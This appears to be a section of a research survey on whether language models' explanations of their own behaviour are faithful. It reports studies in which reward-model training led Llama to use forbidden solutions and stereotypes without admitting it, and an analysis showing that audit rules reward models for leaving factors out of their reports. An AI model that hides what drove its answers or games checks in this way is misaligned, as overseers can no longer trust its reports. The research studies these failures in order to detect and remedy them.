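Karvonen and colleagues used data from CHIVE, their pipeline for finding the causes of odd behaviour, to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. After each of its responses, the model had to say whether a given change to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. The training data contained about 37,000 such questions for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B.

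The researchers then tested the models on planted hints, which this training had not targeted. Half of the hints had changed the model's answer, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside observer, answered the same questions. We calculated the accuracies in the table from the published error rates.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
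|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints in MMLU questions | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints in MMLU questions | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models improved on both kinds of hint. The larger model improved only a little when the hint was a user's opinion, because it still rarely answered yes, but it got better at ranking influential hints above uninfluential ones. Both models also improved on prompts from a different source, a tool that tries to provoke misbehaviour, and did about as well as Opus on them.

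Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training seems to have taught facts about how a model tends to behave, which an outsider can learn equally well. A model's success at predicting itself therefore doesn't mean that it learned to observe its own workings.

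Training on written explanations worked less well. The models learned to write explanations that listed the causes of a behaviour and the experiments supporting each one. Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to five readers of different strengths, who predicted the effects of changes to the prompt. The explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate than they had been with the conversation alone. The trained models confidently described specific experiments that they said would change their behaviour, but the models were often wrong.

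Before training, the smaller model almost never gave the user's opinion as a reason for its answer. Afterwards, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. It had learned to cite something in the prompt as a reason without learning to tell whether it had affected the answer. The larger model learned to distinguish these cases to some extent, and its accuracy in attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%.

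The trained explanations may have been better than these results suggest. For behaviours with one clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the models named the trigger more often after training than before. But Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced the training data and the test.

They also tried to stop training from changing the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. In one experiment with yes-or-no questions, they penalised Qwen3-8B for departing from the original model on ordinary conversations. Its predictions got no better, but its behaviour stayed almost the same, so labels collected before training still applied.

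### Rewards for plausible explanations

Many language models learn from a reward model, a program trained to score responses as people would. The reward model is given the response but not the process that produced it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, showed that training this way can favour plausible explanations over true ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. In a second task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person in a given profession without relying on stereotypes.

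When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each maths problem, accuracy rose from 75% to 94%, while the share of responses that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the rise in accuracy was harmless, since the gap between accuracy with and without the solution shrank slightly. The pronoun task provides clearer evidence. Stereotypical answers rose from 57% to 72%, and the gap between the rates with and without a named profession grew from 8 to 21 points, while admissions rose only from 23% to 30%.

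Ferreira and colleagues propose telling the reward model when a response depended on forbidden information, which it can't see for itself. They run the model again without the information. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response stating that the model used the information, before the reward model scores it. In a stricter version, they add the sentence only if the model gave a correct or stereotypical answer with the information but not without it. The table shows how often trained models depended on the forbidden information without disclosing it, using the larger of two reward models.

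| | Maths problems | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Sentence added after any change | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Sentence added after the loss of a favoured answer | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The remedy worked well for pronouns but barely worked for maths. It also discourages use of the forbidden information more than it encourages disclosure, because responses get the extra sentence whether or not they already included a disclosure. Finally, it requires testers to know in advance which information to remove.

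### Choosing which claims to check

Checking an explanation means rerunning the model with part of its input changed, so testers may be able to check only some of the factors. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking the factors the model reports as important rewards it for leaving factors out.

Suppose a model chooses between two job candidates, and its choice changes half the time when the tester removes a requirement to be punctual. The requirement's true influence is 0.5. The model reports a number, the tester estimates the influence from three trials, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two. Even if the model reports 0.5, the estimate will usually be off, and the average penalty is

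0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.083

If the model reports 0, the tester never checks the factor and the model receives no penalty. If the tester had checked it anyway, the average penalty would have been 0.25 + 0.083 ≈ 0.33, so the model would have done better by reporting the truth. Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor doesn't solve the problem, because it can then gain by exaggerating factors that don't matter.

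Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the report. By our calculation for two factors like this one, reporting the truth beats reporting nothing if more than a quarter of the checks are chosen this way. With ten trials per factor instead of three, 9% would be enough. Five commercial language models switched between omitting factors and reporting them truthfully when the checking rule changed. But the researchers had explicitly stated the payoffs, so it is unclear whether models would learn to omit factors through ordinary training.

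### Deliberately false explanations

A company that runs a model may also want to hide how it works. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a company to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. A lender could similarly refuse an applicant because of their nationality and blame a low income. The applicant can confirm that their income is low and that the lender refused the loan, but not that the low income caused the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a provider can always find an acceptable explanation that fits a single decision, so an applicant can never detect the lie from one explanation.

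Comparing many explanations can reveal that one is false. If nationality affects the decisions, there must be two possible applicants who differ only in nationality and get different results. An explanation that says everyone with their income is refused can't be true of both. Campaigners against discrimination use this method when they send people who differ in one characteristic to the same club. But contradictions may be rare, and an outsider doesn't know where to look. In an experiment with German credit data, Le Merrer and Trédan found that a user who compared several explanations was unlikely to notice a contradiction.

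Access to the model makes the search easier. A tester can take thousands of real applications, change only the nationality in each, and count how many decisions change, without relying on the lender's explanations. If the model is small enough to print in full, the tester can also look for nationality in the printout and check that the printout reproduces the model's decisions. For a large model, trying every input is still impractical. The tester also needs assurance that the lender uses the same model for its real decisions.
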